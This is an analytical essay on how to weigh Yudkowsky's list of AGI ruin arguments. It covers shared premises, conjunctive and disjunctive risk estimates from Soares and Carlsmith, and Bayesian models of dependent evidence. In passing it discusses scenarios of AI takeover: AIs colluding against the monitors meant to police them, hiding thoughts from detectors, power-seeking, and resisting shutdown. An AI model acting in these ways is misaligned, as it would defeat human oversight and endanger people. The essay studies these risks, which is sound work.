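Items 28, 29 and 36 each give a reason why people can't check a superhuman AI's proposals. The AI considers options that we don't, its actions have effects in a world that we only partly understand, and it may exploit facts about human minds that nobody knows. Item 30 depends both on people being unable to check these proposals and on the need for a pivotal act. Two DeepMind raters rejected item 30, one arguing that verifying an answer is easier than producing it and the other objecting to the pivotal act.

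Christiano makes the same point about verification and thinks it holds in nearly every field of research. The 2026 reviewer gives the example of computer security, where AI models were by then much better than the reviewer, but almost everything they did would have made sense if they had explained it. A commenter doubts that this extends to fields like nanotechnology, where engineers might need months or years to understand a design.

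The final six items, 38 to 43, depend on Yudkowsky's judgement of other people. He says that the field can't tell real progress from noise, that he doesn't know how to teach the ability to notice lethal problems, and that nobody else had written such a list. It follows that money won't buy good researchers, that existing plans have obvious holes, and that a surviving world would look different. In response to the claim about the list, a DeepMind rater said they could have written, and often had written, the arguments they agreed with. If several people could have written the list, all six items become weaker.

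### Items that stand largely alone

Six items are missing from the table because their points don't depend on any of its premises. The clearest example is item 27, where Yudkowsky says that training an AI against a detector of bad thoughts will produce partly better thoughts and partly thoughts that are harder to detect. Progress in reading an AI's thoughts would make this warning more relevant, since the warning applies only if somebody has a detector. But item 26 partly depends on item 27, because one DeepMind rater said that interpretability would help to train a safe system if item 27 doesn't hold.

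Item 20, on the errors of human raters, is also largely independent. People already make such errors when judging ordinary answers, so the point would hold even if AI never became superhuman. Item 32 argues against one proposal, building powerful AI by imitating human words. Yudkowsky objects that words are only traces of thought. One commenter noted in 2026 that more researchers were discussing this route when Yudkowsky wrote the list, and that current language models no longer purely imitate people.

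In item 8, Yudkowsky argues that skills developers want will bring skills they don't want, just as a system that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones. The 2026 reviewer thinks experience has refuted this in the sense that matters, because AI companies pay for practice tasks in each field separately and the models improve much faster in the fields they practise. One commenter answered that software engineering is among the skills we would rather AI didn't have, and that nobody can push one skill far ahead without raising the others. Another leaned towards the reviewer's side but said the question was hard to settle without numbers. If the reviewer is right, item 21 is weakened too, because it claims that capabilities generalise further than alignment, and capabilities that don't generalise far can't do that.

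Nearly every technical item assumes items 1 and 2, that AI will go far beyond human ability and could then overpower us. The table omits them because the DeepMind team put both among the items they agreed with most, and the procedure drops premises that nobody in the discussion seriously doubts. But one rater suspected that item 1 was a major source of disagreement with the wider machine-learning community. A table for that audience would need to add item 1, and its row would be the longest.

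Item 4 does not depend on any other item on the list, so it could still hold if the others failed. But several items depend on it, and items 5, 6 and 7 all fail if it does, so its support is not independent of theirs.

### Where the DeepMind raters agreed and disagreed

According to the team's summary, the raters agreed most with items 1, 2, 8, 14, 16, 18, 23, 28 and 36, and disagreed most with 6, 24, 39 and 42. They disliked the idea that the period of danger must end through one drastic act by a few people (6). They didn't think that researchers were confusing the two strategies in item 24, or that their own strategy, corrigible AI, was hopeless. They also rejected the claims that people can't learn to notice lethal problems (39) and that a surviving world would already have the kind of plan Yudkowsky has in mind (42). They were divided on another 16 items.

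The items that depend on a pivotal act got low ratings. Raters disagreed with item 6 and were divided over items 7, 9 and 30, as well as items 4 and 5, which lead up to item 6. One comment on item 9 and one on item 30 objected to the pivotal-act framing, so the low ratings for these items partly reflect the same objection counted more than once.

Two items on coherent goal pursuit received very different ratings. Item 23, that corrigibility is unnatural for a system that reasons about consequences, is among the most agreed with, while item 24, which relies on it, is among the most disputed. The comments explain the difference, as two raters accepted item 23 as a claim about a certain kind of AI but doubted that anyone would have to build that kind. One agreed with the item as stated but disagreed with what they took to be Yudkowsky's view, that everything tends towards pure consequentialism.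 The other thought developers could avoid building arbitrarily consequentialist systems.

The team saw that this was a general problem. People often agreed with an argument as stated but disagreed about how much it added to the risk, and many such cases ended up in the middle of the scale. The post says that separate scores for the statement and its implications would have been better. This matters for anyone citing the exercise, because agreeing with item 23 does not mean agreeing that AI will resist being switched off.

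From the 16 divisive items the team drew seven cruxes, questions whose answers would settle much of the disagreement:

- How powerful does a system or a plan need to be to save the world?
- Is global cooperation so difficult that AGI would have to deploy powerful new technology to make it work?
- Will developers know how capable their models are?
- Will capabilities increase smoothly?
- Will AI become useful for alignment and cooperation before it becomes capable of advanced deception?
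- How strongly does AI development tend towards consequentialism, and how hard is it to avoid?
- How much extra does an aligned AGI cost compared with an unaligned one?

Two of these questions are about whether anyone needs a pivotal act, three are about whether danger will arrive without warning, and one is about coherent goal pursuit. The question about cost belongs with item 4, because a large extra cost would favour careless developers. None is directly about whether developers can set or check an AI's goals, although items 17 and 33 were among the divisive ones. The cruxes fit the table fairly well, but this only weakly confirms the table, because it draws on the same people's comments.

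These are the opinions of eight people on one team in 2022, who had discussed the arguments together, so their ratings are not independent of one another. In a later comment, the organiser guessed that the team's overall agreement had stayed about the same or shifted somewhat towards disagreement, but had not repeated the survey. The organiser had hoped that other groups would run it too, but did not report that any had.

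### What the list was for

Yudkowsky has a good defence against the charge that his list repeats itself, because replies to different objectors will naturally share premises. He wrote that people have different ideas about why AGI would be survivable and want to hear different points first, and he introduced the items as replies to false beliefs held by various people. Several items start by granting what an earlier one denied. A reader who doubts that an AI's inner workings will stay unreadable (25) can go on to item 26, where Yudkowsky supposes that researchers can read them, and then to item 27, where he supposes that researchers train on what they read.

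Yudkowsky also makes only limited claims for single items. He says that the points in items 10 and 16 are each sufficient on their own to defeat whole classes of naive alignment proposals, which is a much smaller claim than that everyone will die. He never presents the 43 items as independent pieces of support. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a later post by someone who had often cited the list, describes it as emphasising specific open technical problems over "the basics", and sets out ten basic reasons instead.

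The defence clears Yudkowsky of padding the list, but it doesn't help readers who treat the list's length as a measure of the danger. Christiano makes a similar distinction. He complains that the list doesn't engage with the most serious hopes for solving alignment. He allows that this may not be its purpose, but says the omission matters a great deal to anyone assessing the probability of doom.

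Christiano also gives a reason to think the list is incomplete. By his count, it raises about 20 technical difficulties. He says that the Alignment Research Center's report on eliciting latent knowledge, roughly the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows, describes at least ten of the same type and severity. By his account, about half of these overlap with Yudkowsky's, and the other half are, if anything, more important. A critic who refuted every shared premise in the table would still have to answer the ones Yudkowsky doesn't list.

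## Deciding whether the items are ways to fail, steps to pass or pieces of evidence

Once the shared premises are on a map, the next choice is how the items combine. Suppose a list makes five claims about a future AI system:

- Its developers will be in a hurry.
- It will have aims they did not intend.
- It will hide those aims.
- The safety tests will miss them.
- Nobody will be able to switch it off.

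If each of the five claims has a 25 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, and any one of them would be enough for a catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe is 76 per cent (1 − 0.75⁵). If a catastrophe needs all five, the chance is about 0.1 per cent (0.25⁵). If the claims are only pieces of evidence, the 25 per cent figures don't determine the chance of catastrophe, which depends on each claim's likelihood ratio.

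Two tests are enough to classify most items. An item is a way to fail if it could bring about the conclusion even if every other item on the list were false. It is a step if the conclusion would no longer hold were that item false and every other one true. An item that meets neither condition is at most a piece of evidence.

The developers' hurry is evidence rather than a way to fail or a step, since hurried people sometimes build safe systems and careful people sometimes build dangerous ones. The unintended aims are a step, because a catastrophe from misalignment can't happen without them. The list therefore mixes steps with evidence, so neither 76 nor 0.1 per cent is the right answer.

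A single item can also contain several steps. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano identifies two in Yudkowsky's argument that AIs set to police one another will cooperate instead. The first is that AIs will cooperate with each other, and the second is that the behaviour developers can check and train for will be useless as a safeguard. Christiano complains that Yudkowsky jumps between the two claims, which obscures that he needs both. If each claim independently had a 70 per cent chance of being true, the argument would have a 49 per cent chance of holding.

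### Soares's list of things that must go right

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put the chance that misaligned AI ruins the world in our lifetimes at over 90 per cent. People had told him that he seemed to expect humanity to hit a narrow target of catastrophe. He answered that survival is the narrow target, because a lot has to go right for humanity to survive.

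He sorted the requirements into three groups. In the wider world, there must be some way of using AGI that stops others from destroying everything. A leading organisation must know of it and have time to carry it out, and governments must not get in the way. On the technical side, alignment researchers must have a central say in how developers build AGI, and they must see every lethal problem early enough to solve it, mostly without an AGI to study. Inside the organisation, the team must tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, notice warning signs and keep the technology from leaking.

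Soares calls ruin disjunctive because failing to meet any one requirement for survival is enough to cause it. He admits that the requirements aren't fully separate, since a good enough technical solution might make up for a badly run team.

In the comments, a reader called titotal pointed out an unstated premise in the model, that an early rogue AI will certainly defeat humanity. Every way to fail depends on this premise, so if it is uncertain, the calculation changes a good deal.

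Take five ways to fail again, each with a 25 per cent chance, but now build each one from two parts. Something has to go wrong, which has a 50 per cent chance for each way, and the rogue AI that results has to be able to defeat humanity, which has a 50 per cent chance overall. Each way on its own still has a 25 per cent chance. But the chance that at least one of them ends in ruin is now

0.5 × (1 − 0.5⁵) = 48 per cent,

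where treating them as independent gave 76. Adding items makes the gap wider. With twenty ways to fail, the independent calculation gives 99.7 per cent, while the corrected one stays just under 50. No number of further ways can take it past 50, because they all fail together if the rogue AI can't win.

Rob Bensinger, who helped to edit the post, defended the hidden premise in reply. He thinks human intelligence is a low bar, and his main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed 2,500 years of human thinking about Go after about 72 hours of playing against itself. He grants that this is a strong hint, not a proof, for science and engineering, where progress depends on data from the physical world. Still, the premise needed an argument of this kind, because listing more ways for organisations to go wrong would not have supported it.

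Soares also raised and accepted the objection that multiplying together the low chances of meeting each requirement gives too low a figure for survival, because the requirements are correlated. He named humanity's general competence as the common cause. A world that can solve one of these problems can probably solve the others. So, he wrote, listing more problems cannot push his estimate of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence.

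That is true only if a competent humanity would be certain to meet every requirement. If it had a 95 per cent chance of meeting each one, its chance of meeting twenty would be only 36 per cent. But the concession means that his figure of over 90 per cent rests mostly on a low opinion of human competence, for which he cites the American government's handling of COVID. He says that rapidly growing competence about AI is the one already known variable that could defeat his whole argument.

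Competence may not be a simple common cause, though. Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, noted in an earlier exchange with Soares that some kinds of incompetence would help. People overreact to small accidents and distrust strange new technology, as they did with nuclear power, and that could slow AI down.

### Hopes can be disjunctive too

If there are many ways to survive, a list of hopes adds up in the same way as a list of dangers. Christiano argues that there are. He also argues that hopes are in one sense more disjunctive than worries, because people trying to solve alignment will exist in almost any future, whereas AI systems trying to cause trouble will exist only if those people have already failed at significant parts of the job. He focuses his research on cases where nearly everything goes badly, but he thinks much of the probability of survival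 comes from easier cases.

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, build a whole estimate on this pattern. They describe four layers of safety, any one of which would save humanity over the next few thousand years:

- The science proves too hard, and AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy us.
- Humanity bans the research.
- Powerful AI has goals that lead it to leave us alone.
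- People reliably detect and disable the systems that don't.

If each of the four layers has a 50 per cent chance of working when the ones before it have failed, the chance of destruction is 6.25 per cent. At 10 per cent for each layer it is 66 per cent, and at 90 per cent it is one in ten thousand. The paper concludes that optimists need to be very confident. Someone who sees an 80 per cent chance that at least one of the first two layers works must still put the chance that one of the others works, if those two fail, at 75 per cent or more to keep the risk of destruction down to 5 per cent.

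They also say that the result depends on whether the holes in the layers are independent, and admit that some overlap. A conflict of interest between humans and AI would make it harder both to give AI friendly goals and to supervise it. If supervision always failed whenever the goals went wrong, the 6.25 per cent chance that every layer fails would double to 12.5. So a hidden common cause can mislead an optimist with a list of safeguards just as it can mislead a pessimist with a list of dangers.

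### Carlsmith's six steps

The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Soares's model with Carlsmith's, in which a catastrophe happens only if six conditions all hold. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) asked whether misaligned AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning roughly one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. The systems he worries about outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy, make plans, and understand what gaining power would do for those plans. In the table, "such systems" means these.

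| Premise | Probability if the earlier ones hold |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of them seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
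| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5 per cent. Carlsmith said he would probably add a point or two for catastrophes that don't fit the premises exactly, and he warned against taking the figure too seriously. His lowest and highest guesses for the premises gave results of about 1 and about 40 per cent. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent.

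He also restated the argument as a list of reasons to expect safety. Perhaps nobody will be able to build such systems by 2070 (35 per cent). If somebody can, perhaps nobody will have a strong incentive to (20 per cent), and so on down the table. Any one of these is enough to avoid the catastrophe he describes, so the conjunctive case for disaster becomes a disjunctive case for safety, with a probability of 95 per cent. The two wordings are mathematically equivalent, but the choice between them may affect which numbers people feel comfortable writing down.

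### The charge that many steps shrink the answer

Yudkowsky calls a common misuse of such calculations the multiple-stage fallacy. *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply by an alignment researcher to a sceptical blogger, lists the three parts of his charge:

1. People don't adjust their beliefs far enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have already happened.
2. They forget that there may be other routes to the same result.
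3. They avoid extreme probabilities, so anyone who adds enough stages can push the answer towards zero.

Carlsmith had made nearly the same three points about his own argument. He warned that people may treat its premises as less correlated than they are, because it is hard to imagine learning that the earlier ones are true.

The fallacy can also produce pessimism. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* imagines dividing the next century into years and giving humanity a 99 per cent chance of surviving superintelligence in each. Each estimate sounds cautious, but together they imply a 63 per cent chance that AI kills everyone by the end of the century. After surviving 67 years of superintelligence, though, people would have learned a lot about how dangerous it was, and 99 per cent might be far too low for the next year.

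The reply to the charge starts from the fact that the multiplication itself is correct. For any three claims,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B if A) × P(C if A and B).

This holds whether or not the claims are independent. So if the answer is wrong, either the probabilities are wrong or somebody has treated an optional step as a necessary one. Carlsmith adds that squeezing an argument into very few premises can hide necessary steps, and that some outcomes do require many things to happen. He tried a version with three premises (65, 35 and 20 per cent) and again got about 5 per cent. He doubted this was much of a check, since he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

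The size of the error depends on what the steps have in common. Five independent steps at 80 per cent each give

0.8⁵ = 33 per cent.

Now suppose that a common factor is present with a 60 per cent chance, for example that alignment is very hard. When it is present, all five steps hold. When it is absent, each step holds half the time, independently. Each step taken alone still has an 80 per cent chance, because 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. But the chance that all five hold is

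0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5⁵ = 61 per cent.

Multiplying gives the same answer if each step's probability is conditioned on the earlier steps holding. The first step is 80 per cent, but the second is 87.5 per cent, because the first step holding makes the common factor more likely. The next three are about 93, 96 and 98 per cent. Few people estimating the fifth step of an argument about the future would write down 98 per cent, even if they had told themselves to assume the first four.

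### The charge applied to a sceptic's five stages

In a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog gave a 90 per cent chance that people build superintelligent agents, a 30 per cent chance that ordinary training fails to align them, and a 30 per cent chance that better methods fail too. He also gave a 40 per cent chance that nobody shuts the systems down after a near miss, and an 80 per cent chance that they can defeat humanity. The product is 2.6 per cent, which he considers appallingly high.

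The blogger knew about the fallacy and denied committing it, since he explicitly assumed at each stage that the earlier safeguards had failed. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* replies that stating this assumption doesn't prevent the fallacy. The blogger also appealed to the uncertainty an outsider would feel about each step, which isn't an estimate of what would happen once the earlier safeguards had failed. The reply also names routes to disaster that the five stages leave out, such as a single rogue system doing irreparable damage while most others behave well.

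His total could be much higher if the stages depend on one another. If ordinary training had failed, that would be a sign that alignment is hard, so the chance of better methods working might be 35 per cent instead of 70. That change raises the total from 2.6 to 5.6 per cent. Systems that had defeated those methods might also be good at hiding, so the chance of a timely shutdown might be half what he said. With both changes, the total is 9.8 per cent, nearly four times his figure. These halvings are only illustrations, and he may have allowed for some of this already. But anyone checking such an argument should ask for two numbers at each stage, the chance without assuming the outcomes of the earlier stages and the chance given those outcomes. If the two are always the same, whoever made the argument has treated the stages as independent.

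Correlation doesn't explain every large disagreement. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), Soares put his own numbers into Carlsmith's three-premise version. He chose 85, 95 and 95 per cent, which multiply to 77 per cent, and suspected that even this was too low, partly because of the multiple-stage problem. His result differed from Carlsmith's by a factor of about fifteen even though they used the same steps, so most of the gap must come from their beliefs about AI and the people building it. Carlsmith guessed that he was giving more weight than Soares to hopeful possibilities on many separate questions, such as how easy alignment is, how suddenly AI improves and how well society copes, and that these differences added up. How much they add up depends on whether the hopes are independent. Sudden progress, for example, would leave less time to solve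 alignment and for society to react, which would weaken two of the hopes together.

### Which way the correction goes

When the items tend to be true together, the chance that all of them hold is higher than it would be if they were independent, and the chance that at least one holds is lower. A pessimist who lists many ways to fail but ignores the premise they share therefore overstates the danger, while a sceptic who lists many steps to catastrophe but ignores what would make them all happen understates it. Each error supports the view of the person making it, which may be why people notice it more easily in an opponent's list.

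One item being true doesn't always make another more likely, though. Carlsmith's fourth premise, more than a trillion dollars of damage, could make his fifth more or less likely. Damage on that scale would suggest that people had ignored earlier warnings and might ignore this one too, but it could also frighten governments into a worldwide ban. He gave the fifth premise 40 per cent after considering both possibilities. If the fear had the stronger effect, treating the two steps as independent would make a catastrophe look too likely, and the sceptic's correction would go the other way. So before adjusting a total for a common cause, it is worth writing down the cause and checking its effect on each item separately.

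## Calculating what several arguments add when they share a premise

Many items on a list of reasons can support the conclusion only as evidence, because they are neither ways to fail nor steps to pass. To calculate how much support they give, we can treat each convincing argument as an observation and work out its likelihood ratio. An argument counts as convincing here if it still looks sound after informed readers have examined it, though it may have a false premise that all of them missed.

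Suppose an investor thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a company is financially sound. Five analysts then each give her a convincing argument that it is, based respectively on the company's cash, debts, sales, costs and order book. How much she should change her mind depends on where the analysts got their figures and on what kind of mistake the figures might contain.

### Five arguments, three answers

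The model comes from Bovens and Hartmann's 2002 paper *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*. In it, an instrument is reliable with probability r. A reliable instrument gives a positive report if the thing it tests for is present and a negative report if it isn't. An unreliable instrument gives a positive report with probability a, whether or not the thing is present.

In the investor's case, a line of argument takes the place of the instrument and a convincing argument takes the place of the positive report. If the figures behind the argument are right, it turns out convincing when the company is sound and unconvincing when it isn't. If the figures are wrong, it turns out convincing with probability a. So

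P(convincing if sound) = r + (1 − r)a

P(convincing if not sound) = (1 − r)a.

With r and a both at 0.5, these come to 0.75 and 0.25, and one argument has a likelihood ratio of 3.

If each analyst used separate figures, the five ratios multiply to 3⁵ = 243. The investor's odds were 1 to 4, so they become 243 to 4, a 98 per cent chance that the company is sound.

Now suppose all five analysts used the company's published accounts, which a careless bookkeeper may have got wrong. If the accounts are wrong, the errors are random, and each argument still has its own 50 per cent chance of turning out convincing. If the company is unsound, all five turn out convincing only if the accounts are wrong and all five arguments happen to come out in the company's favour, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5⁵, or 1/64. If the company is sound, the probability that all five turn out convincing is 0.5 + 1/64,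 or 33/64. The likelihood ratio is 33, and the investor ends up 89 per cent confident that the company is sound.

The answer is very different if the worry is fraud. People falsify accounts to make a company look sound, so a = 1, and false accounts make all five arguments convincing. All five are therefore certain to be convincing if the company is sound, and have a 0.5 probability of being convincing if it is unsound, because that is the probability that the accounts are false. The likelihood ratio is 2, and the investor ends with a 33 per cent probability that the company is sound.

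| Convincing arguments | Separate figures | Same accounts, careless bookkeeper | Same accounts, possible fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| 5 | 243 | 33 | 2 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 1,025 | 2 |
| Chance that the company is sound, after five | 98% | 89% | 33% |

The careless bookkeeper and the fraudster give such different results because the five arguments move the investor's confidence in the accounts in opposite directions. Random errors would rarely favour the company five times in a row, so if she suspects carelessness, her confidence rises from 50 to 86 per cent. Fraudulent accounts would favour the company every time, whereas honest ones would do so only if the company were sound, which she thought unlikely. So if she suspects fraud, her confidence falls to 17 per cent.

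### Why a false shared premise resembles fraud

A false premise shared by several arguments usually behaves like the falsified accounts, even when nobody intends to deceive. Suppose capable AI does not pursue goals coherently, but a group of writers and their readers believe it does. The arguments about the coffee robot and the theorem-proving machine will both look sound to them, because whatever kept them from noticing the error in one argument keeps them from noticing it in the next.

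The careless bookkeeper is a better comparison if the premise leads to predictions that people can check. A false premise will then sometimes produce an argument that plainly fails, so a run of successes is good evidence for the premise. Few such checks are possible for arguments about systems nobody has built yet.

The philosopher François Claveau made a related objection to Bovens and Hartmann in *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis* (2013). He thought it more realistic to model an unreliable source as systematically biased, so that it errs in the same direction every time. With r and a still at 0.5, false accounts would have an even chance of favouring the company, and would favour it either in all five arguments or in none. The five arguments together would have a likelihood ratio of 3, the same as one argument alone, and the investor would end at 43 per cent.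 This is a fairer comparison with separate figures than the fraud case, because each argument alone is as strong as before.

In the fraud case, the likelihood ratio of the whole list is 1/(1 − r), where r is the probability that the shared premise is true. The ratio is 2 if that probability is 50 per cent and 10 if it is 90 per cent. If the investor starts at 20 per cent, one argument from the 90 per cent premise raises her to 71 per cent, while a hundred arguments from the 50 per cent premise raise her only to 33 per cent. Someone who wants to strengthen a list like this would do better to look for evidence about the premise than to write more arguments.

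These calculations assume that the premise bears on the conclusion only through the arguments. That assumption is often wrong. A company in trouble, for example, has more reason to falsify its accounts. Suppose that accounts are honest in 80 per cent of sound companies and 42.5 per cent of unsound ones, which keeps the overall rate at 50 per cent. The ratio in the fraud case then drops from 2 to 1.7, and the investor ends up 30 per cent confident that the company is sound. With a careless bookkeeper, the same link raises the ratio for five arguments from 33 to about 45. Bovens and Hartmann found the same pattern for instruments. A link between the hypothesis and the theory behind the instrument tends to help if false positives are rare and to hurt if they are common. Such links are normal in the AI debate. Coherent goal pursuit, for example, would make a catastrophe more likely whether or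 not anyone had written an argument about it.

### Varied evidence is not always stronger

The investor's numbers agree with an old principle that philosophers of science call the variety-of-evidence thesis. It holds that, other things being equal, more varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly than less varied evidence. Bovens and Hartmann showed that it has exceptions. For two positive reports about the same thing, a pair of separate instruments gives more support than one instrument used twice only if

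1 − 2(1 − a)(1 − r) > 0.

With r and a both at 0.2, the left side is −0.28. Two positive reports from the same instrument then have a likelihood ratio of 7.25, against about 5 for reports from separate instruments. A faulty instrument seldom gives a positive report at this value of a, so two in a row suggest that the instrument works. The exception requires a to be below one half, which means that a faulty instrument usually gives a negative report. It is little help to a list of arguments whose shared premise may contain an error that readers don't notice.

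Under Claveau's assumption of systematic bias, two fully separate sources always give more support than one source used twice. But when he allowed sources to share some faults but not others, he again found cases where support fell as the sources became more independent. This happened only when each source was at least 82 per cent likely to be unreliable.

In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier found exceptions with much more reliable sources by varying what the reports are about. In one example, a hypothesis starts at 50 per cent, and a source that is 75 per cent likely to be reliable reports on the hypothesis's consequences. Each consequence has a 33 per cent chance of occurring if the hypothesis is true and a 1 per cent chance if it is false. If the source is unreliable, its bias has a 33 per cent chance of favouring the hypothesis.

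One positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis to 79 per cent. A second positive report from the same source, about a different consequence, lowers it to 67 per cent. Even if the hypothesis is true, both consequences would occur only about one time in nine, so a biased source becomes the likelier explanation for the reports. A third positive report lowers the probability to 57 per cent, and by the fifth it is 51 per cent, almost where it started.

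Suppose a writer finds a convincing argument for the same conclusion in economics, evolutionary biology, the history of war and computer security. If the conclusion is true, it might still produce good arguments in only some of those fields. After enough successes, another one makes it more likely that the writer's background assumptions already contain the conclusion. This doesn't happen if a true conclusion would reliably produce a good argument in every field.

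Claveau and Grenier calculated in what share of possible settings these reversals occur. Reports on a single consequence gave stronger support than reports on two in 28 per cent of settings when the reports shared one source, and in 18 per cent when the sources were separate. Claveau and Grenier concluded that the thesis is at best a rule of thumb. These percentages don't show how often it fails in practice, since nobody knows which settings real evidence tends to have.

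Part of the case against the thesis depends on how one measures partial independence. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, argued that Claveau's measure is inconsistent. Suppose two sources each have a 62 per cent chance of being reliable, a 1 per cent chance of a favourable bias and a 37 per cent chance of an unfavourable one. If we move them a tenth of the way from fully shared to fully independent, Claveau's formulas give a negative probability, about −0.1 per cent, that the first is reliable and the second has a favourable bias. Under a simpler measure that Landes proposed, the exceptions that came from partial independence disappear. He didn't claim to have vindicated the thesis, because the exceptions that Bovens and Hartmann found remain.

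The variety of evidence thesis has further exceptions under other assumptions about unreliability. In *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, Osimani and Landes let reliable sources make occasional errors and let unreliable ones lean towards the hypothesis without always supporting it, as a trial might if its sponsor hoped for a particular result. In their model, too, one source sometimes gives more support than two. Landes and Destercke, in *On the Value of Varied Evidence for Imprecise Probabilities*, found that the thesis also fails for people who state their beliefs as ranges instead of single numbers. So when two arguments share a premise, we also need to know what they would look like if it were false.

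### How people handle reports that depend on each other

The analysts in the fraud case used the accounts perfectly, but real people make mistakes when they pass on information. In *The problem of dependency*, Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025) calculate the effect in a case like Ana and Ben's, in which two friends each predict a thunderstorm tomorrow. The chance of a storm is 50 per cent before anyone speaks and 68 per cent after one friend does. The second friend raises it to 82 per cent if the two heard different weather reports, and to 76 per cent if they heard the same one.

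The second friend still adds something in the shared case, because the first may have misheard the broadcast. But more friends can only make us surer of what the report said. The report is right only 80 per cent of the time, so they can't raise our confidence in the forecast above 80 per cent. Similarly, several arguments from one premise can make us surer that at least one of them follows correctly from it, but together they can't support the conclusion beyond the probability of the premise.

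Pilditch and colleagues distinguish three ways reports can depend on each other. The people reporting may use the same evidence, talk to each other, or have the same background or training. All three can produce the same agreement, but they call for different calculations. According to the experiments they review, untrained people tend to overlook the repetition when sources use the same evidence, but judge the effect of a shared background somewhat better.

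People may also notice dependence and then fail to act on it. Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch, in *Impact of sequential reports with different source dependencies*, asked 465 people to investigate a warehouse fire. After one expert reported arson, most participants preferred a second expert who hadn't read that report over one who had. But the two second experts' reports changed participants' minds by about the same amount. The design may explain part of this, because everyone read both of these reports and had to imagine not having read one of them. If the result holds up, readers who agree that independent arguments are better may still count dependent ones at full value.

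Pilditch and colleagues also describe a case that the standard models can't handle. Suppose the two friends tell a third friend, Danny, and we hear only from Danny. To calculate what his opinion is worth, we have to supply the probability that he predicts a storm after hearing the two friends. That probability should depend on whether Danny has allowed for their shared source, an adjustment the model was supposed to calculate for us. An expert who has read twenty essays about AI risk and found them persuasive is in Danny's position, so it is safer to do the calculation on the essays' arguments than on the expert's conclusion.

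### Counting arguments instead of observations

It is less obvious how to apply the model to an argument that contains no new observation. The philosopher Alexander Pruss ran into this problem when the philosopher Ted Poston asked him how to calculate the force of several arguments for the existence of God. In *Counting up arguments* (2015), Pruss points out that finding a valid argument means learning that its premises entail its conclusion. That entailment is a necessary truth, so it should have had a probability of 1 all along, and learning it should change nothing.

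Poston's answer became the chapter "The Argument from So Many Arguments". According to Pruss, Poston used an urn model. In the usual version, somebody draws balls from one of two urns without knowing which it is. If three quarters of the balls in one urn are black and one quarter in the other, each black ball drawn has a likelihood ratio of 3. Five black balls, each put back before the next draw, have a combined ratio of 243, the same as the five analysts' figures when they were separate. Five arguments from the same premise are more like five people describing the same ball.

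Pruss instead assumes that each argument has one controversial premise and that any others are secure. If an argument has several controversial premises, he joins them into one. Before anyone finds the arguments, the conclusion and the controversial premises each have a probability of one half, and all are independent. Finding an argument means learning that if its controversial premise is true, so is the conclusion.

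With one argument, there are four equally likely possibilities at the start, depending on whether the premise and the conclusion are each true. The argument rules out the one in which the premise is true and the conclusion false. The conclusion is true in two of the remaining three, so its probability rises from a half to two thirds. The premise is true in only one of them, so its probability falls from a half to a third. A reader who finds the conclusion hard to believe can therefore reasonably trust the premise less after seeing that it implies the conclusion.

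With m arguments for the conclusion and n against, the same reasoning gives

P(conclusion) = 2ᵐ / (2ᵐ + 2ⁿ).

Three arguments for a claim and one against it give it a probability of 80 per cent, and ten for and two against give it 99.6 per cent. Pruss suggests weighing the cosmological, design, religious experience and moral arguments for the existence of God against the argument from evil, which gives a probability of 89 per cent.

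This is the fraud case again, except that each argument has its own set of accounts. Each argument has a likelihood ratio of 2, because it rules out half of the possibilities in which its conclusion is false, namely those in which its premise is true. If all four arguments for God needed the same controversial premise, they would rule out the same possibilities, so their combined ratio would be 2. With the argument from evil on the other side, the probability that God exists would be 50 per cent instead of 89. Pruss mentions that the premises may depend on one another and leaves that for a more careful calculation.

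Applying the formula to the length of lists gives absurd results. Yudkowsky's list has 43 items, and Christiano's has 27 points of disagreement with it. If we counted each as a separate argument about doom that doubled the odds for its side, the lists together would favor Yudkowsky by 2¹⁶ (65,536) to 1, which few people on either side would accept.

The philosopher Graham Oppy (2006, in *Graham Oppy on the Cumulative Case for God*) grants that we can combine several valid arguments into one, with the premise that at least one of the originals has true premises. But he denies that the combined argument must be better than the separate ones. It may be no better if the originals share a premise. If two arguments both depend on the controversial premise p, the combined argument depends on "p or p", which is just p.

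### What these calculations leave out

The investor heard only from analysts who thought the company was sound. Pruss allows for opposing arguments, but he treats each side's premises as independent of the other's. In the AI debate, the two sides often disagree about a single premise. Suppose five arguments for a conclusion need a premise with an 80 per cent chance of being true, and five arguments against it need the same premise to be false. If we treat all ten as independent, the likelihood ratio in favour of the conclusion is 1,024. But together the ten arguments show only that the conclusion is true if the premise is true and false if the premise is false, so the correct ratio is 4, the odds of the premise.

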